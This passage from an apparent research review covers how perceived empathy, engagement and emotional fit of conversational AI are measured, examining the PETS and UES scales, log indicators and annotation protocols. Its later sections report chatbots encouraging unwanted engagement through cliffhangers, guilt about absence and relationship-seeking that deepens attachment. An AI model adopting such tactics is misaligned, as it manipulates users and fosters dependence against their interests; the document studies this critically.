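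A confirmatory factor analysis then tests a chosen structure on new answers. The team made four animated videos and showed one to each of 200 new participants. The 12 items didn't fit the structure quite well enough. The RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should be below about 0.08, was 0.084. The team removed "The system reacted to my emotions" and "The interaction with the system felt very social", then tested the remaining ten items on another 100 people. The RMSEA fell to 0.034. The SRMR, roughly the typical gap between the predicted and observed correlations, was 0.032, and the CFI and TLI, two indices that should be close to 1, were 0.996 and 0.994. This fit is very good, and the evidence is stronger because these people's answers played no part in choosing the items.

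The final statements are:

| Emotional responsiveness | Understanding and trust |
|---|---|
| The system considered my mental state. | The system understood my goals. |
| The system seemed emotionally intelligent. | The system understood my needs. |
| The system expressed emotions. | I trusted the system. |
| The system sympathized with me. | The system understood my intentions. |
| The system showed interest in me. | |
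| The system supported me in coping with an emotional situation. | |

The researchers named the two factors after seeing which items grouped together. The names are their interpretation, because factor analysis doesn't show what a factor measures. Trust fits its group least well, with a loading of 0.60.

Each subscale score is the average of its items. The total is 0.6 times emotional responsiveness plus 0.4 times understanding and trust, which equals the average of all ten answers. Suppose the traveller who received reply A, the right flight with no condolence, gives 20 for emotional responsiveness and 90 for understanding and trust. The traveller who received reply D, a condolence and a flight on the wrong day, gives 80 and 30. The totals are 48 for A and 60 for D, so D is rated more empathic even though its user would miss the funeral. This is a good reason to report the subscale scores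 too, since they show that D scored higher only on emotional responsiveness.

### How consistent the answers are

The usual statistic for internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a questionnaire with *k* items,

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Here are invented answers from four travellers to three items, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

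| | It understood me | It cared about me | It took me seriously | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Traveller 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Traveller 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Traveller 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 14.5 |

The item variances add up to 5.5, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 5.5/14.5), or about 0.93. Alpha is high because a traveller who rates one item high tends to rate the other two high as well, which spreads out the totals. If the answers to the three items were unrelated, the variance of the total would be 5.5 and alpha would be zero.

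PETS has an alpha of 0.96 overall, 0.96 for emotional responsiveness and 0.87 for understanding and trust, which are excellent or good by the usual standards. Similar wording probably raises these values, because goals, needs and intentions are close to synonyms in a short conversation with a machine. Pooling people who watched very different videos probably raises them too. The robot in one video averaged 76.2 for emotional responsiveness and the office software in another averaged 11.2, so people who saw the robot tended to rate all six items high and people who saw the software tended to rate them all low. Alpha would probably be lower among customers who had all used the same booking system.

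Test–retest reliability is whether people give similar ratings on two occasions when the thing they are rating hasn't changed. Twelve weeks after the final test, 51 of the 100 participants repeated it. The intraclass correlation between their two sets of scores was 0.94 for the total, 0.96 for emotional responsiveness and 0.80 for understanding and trust. This measure has a maximum of 1 and falls if people change places in the ranking or if their scores all rise or fall. The differences between the videos probably raised these correlations too. The videos also stayed the same over the twelve weeks, but conversations with a chatbot vary, so in live use a changed score could mean an unreliable rater or a different conversation.

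PETS scores also differed widely between the empathic and non-empathic videos. The difference in means was 2.65 standard deviations for emotional responsiveness, 1.12 for understanding and trust, and 2.12 for the total. Psychologists often call 0.8 a large effect. But one comparison was between a talking, blushing robot and a touch-screen app for logging moves in a board game. These differ in voice, body and initiative as well as in empathy, and Schmidmaier and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for how human-like the systems appeared. PETS scores may not differ reliably when the contrast is smaller, such as between one sentence of condolence and a paragraph.

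They also asked 96 people to fill in PETS alongside other questionnaires. Its subscales correlated only 0.10 and 0.13 with a standard usability scale, so PETS doesn't just measure ease of use. Correlations with questions about whether user and system understood each other's feelings and messages were moderate, between 0.43 and 0.53. The understanding and trust subscale correlated 0.30 with one part of an established questionnaire on trust in automated systems, but almost zero with the other part. The team reasonably counts this as evidence that PETS measures something distinct, but it is an odd result for a subscale named partly for trust. All these correlations are rough because the statistical models behind them fit noticeably worse than the PETS model itself.

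### Whether PETS measures emotional fit

Neither PETS nor any of those other questionnaires has an item on whether the system's emotion suited the situation. The 55 statements that failed the expert ratings included "The system reacted appropriately", "The system considered the context", "The system reacted at the right time" and "The system was patronizing", which together come close to a questionnaire about emotional fit. The experts were judging relevance to empathy, so they had reason to reject these statements, since a system can react appropriately without empathy. Because PETS lacks such items, a high score is not direct evidence of fit.

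Every negative statement was also dropped during development, including "The system was purely functional", which lasted until the factor analysis. A traveller who finds reply C's paragraph of condolence embarrassing therefore has no item for saying so. The traveller would presumably give "The system expressed emotions" a high rating, because it did. They could give "The system seemed emotionally intelligent" a lower rating, but someone who wanted more sympathy might lower it by the same amount, and the score would not show whether the reply had too much sympathy or too little.

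The scenarios may have pushed the scale further in this direction. To make a system empathic, the scriptwriters gave it lines such as "I know how it feels to..." and "I'm getting angry too...", which many users would know couldn't be true of software. The items kept were those whose ratings rose and fell together across these scenarios, so the scale probably gives such lines more credit than a real user would. Participants in the development studies never talked with any of the systems. They judged how a system treated an imagined or animated user, even though the items use the word "me".

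Schmidmaier and colleagues wanted a questionnaire that would work for robots, chatbots, kiosks and phone apps, because earlier ones were mostly tied to one kind of system or situation and had little validation. A statement about reacting to the user's stress was too narrow for that range. They used scripted scenarios to have full control over what each system did. They left out negative statements partly because a balanced set would have meant rewriting items that came from the experts. They acknowledge that an all-positive scale may produce higher scores, since some people tend to agree with whatever they read.

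These are good reasons when comparing two versions of a booking system. An upward bias that affects both versions equally does little harm, and customers are more likely to answer ten quick items than forty. A company could also ask "The system reacted appropriately" as a separate question, without adding it to the PETS score. The PETS items support claims about how much empathy people perceived, but not the developers' broader description of PETS as measuring the "adequacy" with which a machine simulates empathic behaviour.

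### PETS after real conversations

Later studies have used PETS with people who had just talked to a system. *Using a Secondary Channel to Display the Internal Empathic Resonance* (Schmidmaier, Rupp and Mayer, 2025) asked 188 people to talk to a chatbot running on GPT-4o-mini about a difficult situation involving another person, such as a disagreement at work. The chatbot generated "inner thoughts" of about five words for everyone, such as "Feeling betrayed can be isolating", but only half the participants saw them, in a separate box.

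The median PETS score was 64.5 without the box and 74.0 with it. This effect was small, about a third of a standard deviation, compared with 2.12 standard deviations for the videos. It is a more realistic test of PETS for comparing systems that differ by a few words. PETS did detect the difference, though the researchers don't know whether participants took the thoughts as authentic.

Scores differed about as much between groups of users. Women gave a median score of 73.8 and men 65.3. People who discussed something emotionally challenging gave 72.4, against 62.5 for the rest, and those who often used mental health apps gave 79.5, against 68.3. An airline whose system scores 74 can't conclude that it is more empathic than a rival's that scores 65 unless similar people used both for similar problems. Within one experiment, randomly assigning people to the two versions solves this problem.

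The two subscales gave different results in *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 234 people described a personal problem to a chatbot and received a suggestion. Before the suggestion, one group saw a five-second statement about the chatbot's intention to be supportive, another saw one about its reliance on expert knowledge, and a third saw nothing. The instructions for generating the suggestion were the same in all three groups.

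| Statement before the suggestion | Emotional responsiveness | Understanding and trust | PETS total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 49.1 | 65.4 | 55.6 |
| Expert | 39.2 | 71.6 | 52.2 |
| None | 35.2 | 61.7 | 45.8 |

The supportive statement scored highest on emotional responsiveness, and the expert statement scored highest on understanding and trust, though its lead over the supportive statement there was not statistically significant. The totals, 55.6 for the supportive statement and 52.2 for the expert one, look similar and don't show this difference. The expert version might well be the better choice for a booking system despite its lower total, because customers mainly need to believe that the system has understood their request.

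Cox and colleagues also asked participants to explain their answers, which is the closest any of these studies came to checking emotional fit. Many of those who saw the supportive statement felt cared for, but some found the idea of a chatbot expressing emotion "weird", "inauthentic" or "patronizing", a word that the PETS experts had rejected. One participant, who had asked about a habit, said the subject "didn't necessitate deep emotional support". The group that saw the supportive statement still had the highest average for perceived empathy, so the average did not reflect these objections.

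Emotional responsiveness ratings also depended on the topic, averaging 45.4 when people asked about difficult feelings and 36.9 when the same people asked about habits. Ratings of understanding and trust did not differ significantly. Most airline bookings are less emotional than either topic. It's hard to know how someone who has just changed a seat should rate whether the system "supported me in coping with an emotional situation", and a low rating wouldn't mean the system had done anything wrong.

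Other researchers have also used PETS after live interaction, with a conversational agent in *Empathic Prompting* (2025) and a robot in *A Robot That Listens* (2025). None of the conversations in these studies ended in a booking, a refund or a repair, so it is still largely unknown how PETS scores change when a system is kind but gets the task wrong.

### The same scale in another language

The most thorough re-test of PETS again used videos. In *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale*, Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues (2026) translated PETS into Chinese and compared 200 people in mainland China with 200 English-speaking participants from an earlier study. The English item "sympathized with me" leaves unclear whether pity is meant. For the Chinese version, they rejected a common word for sympathy because it often implies pity, and chose one closer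 to empathy.

Alpha was 0.94 for the Chinese version. The researchers also tested measurement invariance, which is whether the items relate to the factors in the same way in both groups. If they do, equal scores should mean roughly the same thing in both languages. The tests supported invariance, although the RMSEA was slightly above 0.08 throughout. The two factors, "emotional responsiveness" and "understanding and trust", correlated at 0.94 in the Chinese answers and 0.85 in the English ones, and a one-factor model fit the Chinese answers nearly as well as the two-factor model. The split between the factors may therefore depend partly on who is answering.

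The two groups rated the empathic systems about equally, but the Chinese participants rated the non-empathic ones much higher than the other group did, with medians up to 52 points higher for emotional responsiveness. The researchers suggest three possible explanations: Chinese respondents may be less inclined to use the low end of a scale, the groups were recruited by different companies, or people in China may interpret a lack of expressed emotion differently. They can't tell from the data how much each contributed. The difference matters particularly for task-oriented systems, because a plain booking system resembles the non-empathic systems in the videos. An airline's scores could therefore rise after it launches in China, even if the system's emotional expression hasn't changed.

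### Other recent measures

PETS has not become the standard that its developers hoped for. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) used a different measure of perceived empathy, rated from 1 to 7. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) still borrowed from a scale for people. It developed its sycophancy scale from 30 candidate items, using factor analysis, but measured empathy with one adapted statement, "The responder is empathetic." That may be enough for a secondary measure, but each person has to decide what "empathetic" means.

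*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) began with separate groups of items for human-likeness, cognitive empathy and affective empathy, but merged them into one construct called "humanlikeness". In PETS, by contrast, empathy and human-likeness correlated at only about 0.35. The two studies used different items and users, and factor analysis can only group the answers it is given. Still, if users rated a booking system as empathic mainly because it sounded like a person, that would be a serious problem.

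One of that survey's candidate items does mention appropriateness: "The chatbot expresses sadness or empathy appropriately when I share emotional experiences." This is closer to the right question, but a user who disagrees might mean that the chatbot expressed no emotion, too much or the wrong one. A response scale from "far too little" to "far too much" would at least separate the first two.

*SENSE-7* (2025) is more promising. Its classification of empathic behaviour, as users perceive it, includes practical help, among other things, as well as understanding and feeling. It also assumes that empathy has to suit the user's goals, expectations and emotional state, which change during a long conversation. That is closer to emotional fit than asking whether the system expressed emotions. The traveller might welcome sympathy when first mentioning the funeral and want only a departure time a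 few messages later.

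## How is engagement measured?

Researchers measure engagement either by asking users about it or by looking at what they did. A company's logs cover every customer, including those who ignore questionnaires, but they rarely show why people behaved as they did. O'Brien and Toms (2010), in *The development and evaluation of a survey to measure user engagement*, point out that someone who spends a long time on one screen may be engaged or confused about how to leave it.

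### The User Engagement Scale

O'Brien and Toms built a questionnaire, the User Engagement Scale (UES). They started with 459 possible items, 109 from existing scales and 350 from interviews with people who shopped, searched, studied or played games online. They cut the list to 186 with the help of an outside researcher, then tested successively shorter versions in surveys of 440 and 802 online shoppers. The final 31 items formed six factors: focused attention, perceived usability, aesthetic appeal, novelty, felt involvement (being drawn in and having fun) and endurability (whether the experience was a success that the user would recommend or repeat).

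Later studies that used the whole scale mostly found four factors. O'Brien, Cairns and Hall (2018), in *A practical approach to measuring user engagement*, re-analysed the original answers and merged novelty, felt involvement and endurability into one factor, reward. They also chose three items per factor for a 12-item short form. In answers from 344 people who had searched for books, the reliability of the short form's four subscales ranged from 0.70 to 0.88.

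The short form isn't equally suitable for every conversation. Here are its items, with a judgement of how well each group suits a refund or a rebooking:

| Factor | Short-form items | Suitability for a short service chat |
|---|---|---|
| Focused attention | I lost myself in this experience; the time I spent using the system just slipped away; I was absorbed in this experience | Poor, since few customers want this |
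| Perceived usability (reverse-scored) | I felt frustrated while using the system; I found it confusing to use; using it was taxing | Good |
| Aesthetic appeal | The system was attractive; it was aesthetically appealing; it appealed to my senses | Poor for plain text or a phone call |
| Reward | Using the system was worthwhile; my experience was rewarding; I felt interested in this experience | Good for "worthwhile", doubtful for the other two |

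Some items found only in the long form, such as "I felt in control" and "I could not do some of the things I needed to do", also suit a service chat because they are about whether the service worked. A company can ask about that without calling it engagement. O'Brien and colleagues encourage researchers to use single subscales if they make clear that they are measuring only one part of engagement.

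The overall score is harder to defend here. Suppose one traveller rebooks a flight in two minutes and another spends an anxious hour doing the same thing. These are invented but plausible averages, with the usability answers already reversed so that 5 is best:

| | Two-minute rebooking | Anxious hour |
|---|---|---|
| Focused attention | 1.33 | 4.67 |
| Perceived usability | 5.00 | 2.33 |
| Aesthetic appeal | 2.67 | 2.67 |
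| Reward | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Overall engagement | 3.08 | 3.25 |

The second traveller got worse service than the first but had a higher engagement score. O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that a high total is always desirable. They publish no norms for low or high engagement, and leave researchers to decide what level is adequate and which factor matters most for a particular system.

Their data suggest that absorption can be quite separate from the rest of the scale. In the first shopping survey, only one of the seven focused attention items loaded above 0.3 on a single general engagement factor. In the second, a survey of one company's recent customers, all seven loaded at 0.57 or higher. Among the book searchers, the item on whether the system was taxing was barely related to general engagement, possibly because the task was easy.

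### Engagement and rapport with a language tutor

Kurata, Saeki and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of Engagement and Rapport Scales for Evaluating User Experience*, wrote a questionnaire specifically for conversation. They recruited 74 Japanese university students who were learning English and analysed answers from the 71 who finished. Each student did two tasks with an experienced human tutor and the same two with a virtual agent running on GPT-4. The tasks were asking a teacher for a deadline extension and arguing about social media. Half the students started with the tutor and half with the agent.

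After every task the students answered 21 questions on a scale from 1 to 5, with three questions for each of seven components:

| Component | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Behavioural engagement | Did you try to talk as much as possible? |
| Cognitive engagement | Were you able to stay focused on the conversation? |
| Emotional engagement | Did you feel stress or frustration in the conversation? (reversed) |
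| Social engagement | Did you have favorable feelings toward the one you were talking to? |
| Rapport: face management | Did you feel that the one you were talking to respected you? |
| Rapport: mutual attentiveness | Did you feel that the one you were talking to was interested in you? |
| Rapport: coordination | Did you feel that you had a good conversation? |

The mutual attentiveness questions are about how involved the *partner* seemed, which some researchers call engagement, so here that quality counts towards rapport.

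Cronbach's alpha was between 0.863 and 0.931 for social engagement and between 0.726 and 0.932 for the rapport components. It was lower for the other three engagement components, and only 0.238 for cognitive engagement with human tutors. If three items vary about equally, an alpha of 0.238 means their average correlation is only about 0.09, so how focused a student felt would, on average, barely predict whether the same student felt immersed or undistracted. The students may still have paid close attention to their tutors, but the average of those three answers is a poor measure of it.

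Kurata and colleagues suspect that some students missed the reversal of two questions, one on distraction and one on stress or frustration. This is plausible, since each student answered 84 questions in all. Another likely cause is that most ratings of the tutors were close to the maximum, which left little room for answers to different questions to vary together.

The researchers then used factor analysis to compare their proposed components with a simpler model that had one factor for engagement or one for rapport. A higher CFI and a lower RMSEA mean a better fit:

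| Questionnaire, partner and task | CFI: one factor | CFI: components | RMSEA: one factor | RMSEA: components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, tutor, role-play | 0.887 | 0.961 | 0.127 | 0.079 |
| Engagement, tutor, discussion | 0.869 | 0.939 | 0.128 | 0.093 |
| Engagement, agent, role-play | 0.871 | 0.948 | 0.153 | 0.103 |
| Engagement, agent, discussion | 0.853 | 0.960 | 0.157 | 0.087 |
| Rapport, tutor, role-play | 0.977 | 0.983 | 0.074 | 0.067 |
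| Rapport, tutor, discussion | 0.846 | 0.879 | 0.192 | 0.180 |
| Rapport, agent, role-play | 0.981 | 0.984 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| Rapport, agent, discussion | 0.897 | 0.916 | 0.189 | 0.181 |

Splitting engagement into four components clearly improved the fit, but only one of the four engagement models had an RMSEA below the usual limit of about 0.08. Kurata and colleagues rely more on the SRMR, which is steadier in small samples and stayed below 0.08 for every component model. The evidence for splitting rapport into three components is weaker. In the role-play, AIC and BIC, two indices that penalise extra complexity, were slightly better for the single-factor model.

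The tutors scored significantly higher than the agent on every component. Averaged over all 21 questions, the tutors scored 4.45 and the agent 3.60 for the role-play, and 4.44 and 3.53 for the discussion. But as with the PETS videos, such a large contrast doesn't show whether the questionnaire could distinguish two versions of one agent. The gap in cognitive engagement is also hard to interpret because the tutor ratings were so inconsistent.

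The sample is small for this kind of analysis. The four-component engagement model estimates 31 quantities from 71 people, and the researchers adjusted it to let the errors on the two reversed questions correlate. All the students came from one private university. Kurata and colleagues say that other kinds of conversation need more research, and some of the questions wouldn't transfer. For example, an airline has no reason to want customers to "try to talk as much as possible", but it could reasonably ask whether they felt stress or frustration.

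### What logs can show

The usual behavioural indicators are the number of turns, the length of the session, return visits and response effort, which is how much work the user puts into each message, for instance in words. The earlier example of XiaoIce showed how easily a turn count can stand in for something else. In a service conversation, all four indicators can mislead at once. Consider two invented logs from an airline:

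| Time | Holiday log | Refund log |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes 0–5 | Customer asks about flights to Lisbon in May | Customer requests a refund for a cancelled flight |
| Minutes 6–12 | Compares two weeks and asks about a stopover in Porto | Gives the booking number twice, then rewords the request |
| Minutes 13–19 | Asks about seats and luggage | Rejects a voucher and explains again that they want the money back |
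| Minute 20 | Books the trip | Leaves with no refund |
| Next day | Returns to add a suitcase | Returns to request the refund again |

Suppose two customers each have a first session of 20 turns that lasts 20 minutes, write 15 words per message on average, and come back once. These indicators are identical for both customers, but the first was interested in a trip, while the second had a problem that the system didn't solve.

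The wording of the messages helps distinguish the two cases. *TRACE* (2026) lists signs of dissatisfaction in conversation logs, including rephrasing ("I meant..."), repeating a question and ending a session abruptly. The refund log has all three. But the list gives an abrupt ending the same weight as a thumbs-down, and a satisfied customer may also close the window as soon as the confirmation arrives. The database is better evidence, since it contains a new booking in one case and no refund in the other.

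Longer conversations don't always involve more effort from the system. In the simulated complaints studied by Ng and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the longest replies but had relatively short conversations, while Llama 3.3 70B wrote the shortest replies and had some of the longest conversations. Neither long replies nor long conversations necessarily meant progress towards resolving the complaint. Brief messages from users are ambiguous too. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, collected 2,148 chats in which people played customers, and most of the customers' messages were emotionally neutral. A flat "yes, Tuesday" is normal in customer service and needn't mean that the person has lost interest.

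Body signals such as skin conductance can show arousal, but O'Brien and colleagues note that arousal, like time spent on a task, can indicate either engagement or frustration. Researchers have tried to separate the two by combining such signals with questionnaires, which still rely on users' own reports.

### When engagement is a suitable goal

Whether a system should try to increase engagement depends largely on whether the user's goal requires time and effort in the conversation. Someone learning English improves by speaking it, so getting a student to say more is part of a tutor's job. Kurata and colleagues cite research that links engagement in learning with motivation, continued study and lower dropout rates.

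Studies of professional training also use the User Engagement Scale (UES). In *When Avatars Have Personality* (2025), physicians who practised with conversational avatars gave average UES short-form scores of 4.83 for reward and 3.83 for focused attention. These scores suggest that they valued the practice, but a separate test is needed to show whether they learned anything. In *Evaluating Scaffolding-Oriented Multi-Agent Large Language Model System for Clinical Interview Training* (2026), participants took an examination before filling in the UES. O'Brien and colleagues warn that taking a knowledge test first can influence how people rate the experience.

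Coaching and mental-health support also depend on people continuing to take part. Shirvani, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to an AI Mirror*, argue that engagement keeps people in a programme long enough for it to work, though it doesn't guarantee better mental health. In their experiment with 180 people, chatbots that imitated the user's way of talking produced more emotional and cognitive engagement than a generic counsellor. By cognitive engagement they mean how well users think the programme suits their goals, whereas Kurata and colleagues mean concentration. The first meaning is probably more useful for a booking system, since customers can think the system suits their goals without concentrating on it for long.

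For refunds, rebookings and most repairs, customers want to spend less time. A company could still want them to read an important question carefully or to return when they next need a flight. In other tasks, customers may value some of the time they spend. Someone planning a trip to Lisbon may enjoy comparing options, and someone making a complaint may want to tell the whole story. Even a tutor can hold a student's attention with chat unrelated to the lesson.

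*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gives an evaluator a list of tactics for detecting engagement that the user didn't ask for, such as withholding information to create a cliffhanger, making the user feel guilty for being away, and inviting the user to return without a concrete reason. An airline's "message us if your connection changes" would pass because the invitation is tied to a task, but "I'm always here for you" would fail.

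### Engagement, attachment and dependence

Research on AI companionship gives further reasons not to treat more use as better. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot. This is a correlation, and people who are already deeply involved may both write such messages and talk for longer. Still, a team that measured only conversation length would have counted those chats as successes.

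In an experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) wanted to separate "liking", how pleasant or engaging people find an experience, from "wanting", the desire to continue it. They altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less likely to seek a relationship with the user, for example by simulating emotion or claiming to have had human experiences. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of the model for short conversations every weekday for four weeks.

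In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 0–100 scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points. Yet sadness at the end of conversations, which the researchers used as a sign of attachment, increased over the month, and it increased faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Participants didn't find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, and the month of use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health. They found the moderately relationship-seeking versions most appealing.

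These conversations were about feelings or politics, with no booking to complete, but they show a problem with relying on a single questionnaire after a first conversation. It would have overestimated how engaging people later found the warmer versions. Asking only whether people wanted to continue would have missed the fall in enjoyment.

The same experience can also count as engagement on one questionnaire and as a symptom on another. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 adults a year after asking why they used AI. Their measure of problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control and that interferes with their lives, includes "I become fully absorbed when using AI conversational agents". The UES includes "I was absorbed in this experience". The first item describes a habit and the second a single occasion, but someone who often becomes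 absorbed would score high on both.

Problematic use correlated 0.44 with how often people used AI and 0.69 with using it for emotional purposes, such as managing feelings. This supports asking what people use a system for as well as how much they use it. But some of the stronger correlation may arise because the two measures ask similar questions, since the questionnaire that Suh and colleagues adapted already covers turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness. Problematic use was also uncommon, with only seven people averaging above the midpoint of the scale.

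*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) defines overreliance on AI for emotional support by qualities such as use becoming compulsive, crowding out other sources of support or reducing the person's autonomy, rather than by a fixed limit on the amount of support. It also cites a questionnaire that separates dependence on AI for tasks from emotional dependence. A consultant who rebooks flights through an airline's system every week may depend on it heavily for travel without any emotional attachment to it. If the consultant returns because the system keeps booking the wrong flights, the log will still contain many return visits, even though the consultant probably wants to switch airlines.

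## How do annotators judge whether a reply's emotion fits?

Researchers have annotators judge individual replies because a questionnaire or a log can show that a conversation went badly without showing which message was at fault. The annotators read or listen to each reply and answer set questions. The simplest schemes have three questions, while in the more detailed ones annotators rate logic, emotion and social convention separately.

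### Three questions from 2019

Many researchers took their questions from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 conversations that Rashkin and colleagues published in 2019. In each conversation, one crowd worker described a situation linked to one of 32 emotions and another worker responded. Sesagiri Raamkumar and Loh (2024), in *Towards a Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Empathetic Conversational Systems*, give the wording of the questions that later studies put to raters:

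- Empathy: did the responses show "understanding of the feelings of the person talking about their experience"?
- Relevance: did they seem "appropriate to the conversation", and were they on-topic?
- Fluency: could the rater understand them, and did the language seem accurate?

The empathy question doesn't define what counts as showing understanding. A reply might show it by naming the emotion, expressing sorrow or fixing the problem behind the distress. The question also doesn't mention timing or set an upper limit on emotion. The word "appropriate" appears only under relevance, where the follow-up question ties it to the topic. A rater who finds a reply on-topic and understanding but much too effusive has nowhere to say so.

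In the funeral example, replies B, C and D could all get full marks on all three questions. D has the wrong date, but it is still on-topic and fluent. Reply A books the right flight without mentioning the death, so each rater has to decide whether getting the traveller there in time shows an understanding of feelings.

These questions, or similar ones, became standard. Lee and colleagues surveyed 21 empathetic systems, 15 of which had been rated on graded scales, typically for empathy, relevance and fluency. Relevance and fluency don't measure empathy, so raters had to express their whole judgment of a reply's emotion in a single empathy score.

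Sesagiri Raamkumar and Loh propose a longer list, with eight questions about each reply and six statements about the whole dialogue. Raters would say, for example, whether a reply consoles the person, explores the situation further or seems judgemental. The statement that comes closest to covering emotional strength is that the supporter "exhibits sufficient emotion towards the seeker's issues". But "sufficient" only sets a minimum, so a rater who found C's paragraph of condolence excessive would still have to agree. Another question asks whether the supporter is reacting emotionally or trying to mirror the person's emotions. A rater could answer "yes" whether the supporter showed calm concern for a furious traveller or became furious too. Sesagiri Raamkumar and Loh had not yet tried these questions on human raters.

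### Filtering, choosing and rating

In *Socio-Emotional Response Generation*, Vanel, Ramos Vela and colleagues (2024) designed a more detailed protocol to test whether a model writes better replies if it first plans which emotions and conversational moves to use. The models they compared, from GPT-2 to a 13-billion-parameter relative of Llama 2, are out of date, but the protocol would work with any model.

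Three professional annotators with master's degrees in linguistics or language technology judged replies to 300 short contexts, each three turns long, from the DailyDialog collection. Each context had 24 candidate replies, 23 from the models and one from the original dialogue, and about 19 remained after duplicates were removed. The annotators saw the replies in random order and didn't know which one a person had written.

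In the first step, two annotators per context removed replies that didn't make sense there, paying attention to how specific each reply was. "Same" is a possible answer to "I love tea", but it would fit countless other conversations, while "I do too, especially black tea" is specific. On average, nine replies survived. In the second step, each annotator picked the best three of the survivors, again for consistency and specificity. In the third, all three annotators rated the chosen replies for 59 of the contexts, about 250 replies in all:

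| Axis | What the annotator judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Whether the reply is interesting and specific | 1 to 3 |
| Logical | Whether it is fluent | 1 to 3 |
| Logical | Whether its style matches the conversation | 0 or 1 |
| Emotional | Which emotions it expresses | Choice from a list |
| Emotional | Whether its emotional tone suits the context | 1 to 3 |
| Social | Whether its conversational moves suit the context | 1 to 3 |
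| Social | Whether it speaks for the right person | 0 or 1 |

For emotional tone, a 1 means the tone is confusing or makes no sense, a 2 means it roughly matches, and a 3 means it is consistent with the context and respects social expectations. This scale comes closer to measuring emotional fit than the 2019 empathy question, because a reply can get a 3 without expressing any emotion if none is called for. But a 2 doesn't show whether the reply had too much emotion, too little, or the right amount at the wrong moment.

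The social ratings cover less than their names suggest. Annotators choose from four conversational moves: informing, asking, directing and committing to something. Their instructions count "I'm sorry to hear about Suzy's cold" as informing, so a condolence and a departure time would get the same label. The last item checks only that the reply comes from the right speaker. For example, one model was asked to continue as a patient with a headache but offered to prescribe an ointment. Annotators are not asked directly whether a paragraph of sorrow suits an airline.

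### What the socemo index measures

Vanel and colleagues combined the ratings into a single figure for each model, the "socemo" index. With the ratings converted to a common scale from 0 to 1, it is

socemo(*m*) = 1 / (*N* × *k*) × Σ (logical + emotional + social) / 3

where *N* is the number of contexts (59), *k* is the number of annotators (3), and the sum runs over all the ratings of model *m*'s replies. (The printed formula leaves out the division by three, but the text describes a mean and the reported percentages fit that reading.)

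If the annotators chose none of a model's replies for some context, that context adds nothing to the sum but still counts in *N*. The index is therefore roughly the share of contexts in which the model got a reply through, multiplied by the average rating of those replies. Dividing the index by the average rating gives an estimate of the share:

| Who wrote the reply | Logical | Emotional | Social | socemo | Estimated share of contexts |
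|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human author of the dialogue | 94 | 98 | 100 | 69 | 71% |
| Best model on the index | 94 | 97 | 99 | 51 | 53% |
| GPT-2 Small without planning | 90 | 100 | 94 | 13 | 14% |

GPT-2 Small has the highest emotional score of the three and by far the lowest index. Nearly all of the difference in the index comes from how often annotators selected a reply, which they did based on consistency and specificity. Differences in the index therefore mostly reflect relevance rather than emotional quality.

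The weighting was reasonable because GPT-2 Small's perfect 100 is based on about eight contexts, and a model shouldn't win because a handful of its replies were fine. Still, the separate scores and the selection rate are more informative than their product. If one airline's system has a reply selected in half of all cases, with perfect ratings, and another always has a reply selected, with ratings averaging 50, both have an index of 50 but need quite different repairs.

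The replies that survived the filter scored about equally well on all three axes, whichever model wrote them. Every model scored between 97 and 100 on emotion, whether or not it planned emotions, so these ratings could hardly show whether planning improved emotional fit. Annotators had probably already discarded the jarring replies, although nobody had asked them to filter for emotion. A three-point scale also leaves little room to distinguish acceptable replies from excellent ones. The dialogues were scripted everyday conversations for English learners, which probably pose fewer emotional difficulties than a log of complaints.

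Filtering saves a lot of work, but it would remove some of the cases that matter most for a task-oriented system. In the funeral example, annotators might discard reply D at the first step because a flight on the wrong day contradicts the request. Nobody would then rate its condolence, and the airline wouldn't learn that its system expresses sympathy but gets dates wrong. Annotators could also rate a random sample of unfiltered replies, which would solve this.

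### One turn or the whole dialogue

Raters who see one message and one reply can say exactly which reply went wrong, and many raters can judge the same reply. But they can't notice repetition across replies, which Lee and colleagues found in a system called CEM. It gave only 795 different replies to 5,255 prompts, while the human listeners in the same dialogues gave 5,201.

A test that covers only the first exchange can also miss a decline in later replies. A small 2020 chatbot called MIME answered a frightened person's first message about noises in the house sensibly, with "oh my goodness, that is not good". Two messages later, it told the same person "i am sure that you are a good feeling".

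Timing is even harder to judge from a single turn. A condolence is appropriate after the traveller first mentions the funeral, but it becomes tiresome if the system repeats it in all of the next five messages, even though each might look considerate by itself.

A rating of the whole dialogue covers every turn but doesn't show which one caused the problem. Averaging the ratings of separate turns can hide a bad reply. If raters give three smooth booking messages a 5 each and a cheerful answer to the news of a death a 1, the average is 4, but the traveller will probably remember the cheerful answer. It makes sense to collect both kinds of rating and have raters mark the turn that most affected their overall judgement.

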